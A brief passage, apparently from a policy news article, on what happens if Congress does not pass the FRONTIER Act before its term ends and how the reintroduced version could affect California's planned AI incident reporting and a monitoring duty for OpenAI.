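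If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in January, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The version they choose will matter to California. As introduced, the bill could block the wider incident reporting that Newsom wants, and perhaps OpenAI's monitoring duty, whereas Trahan's November outline would allow both.
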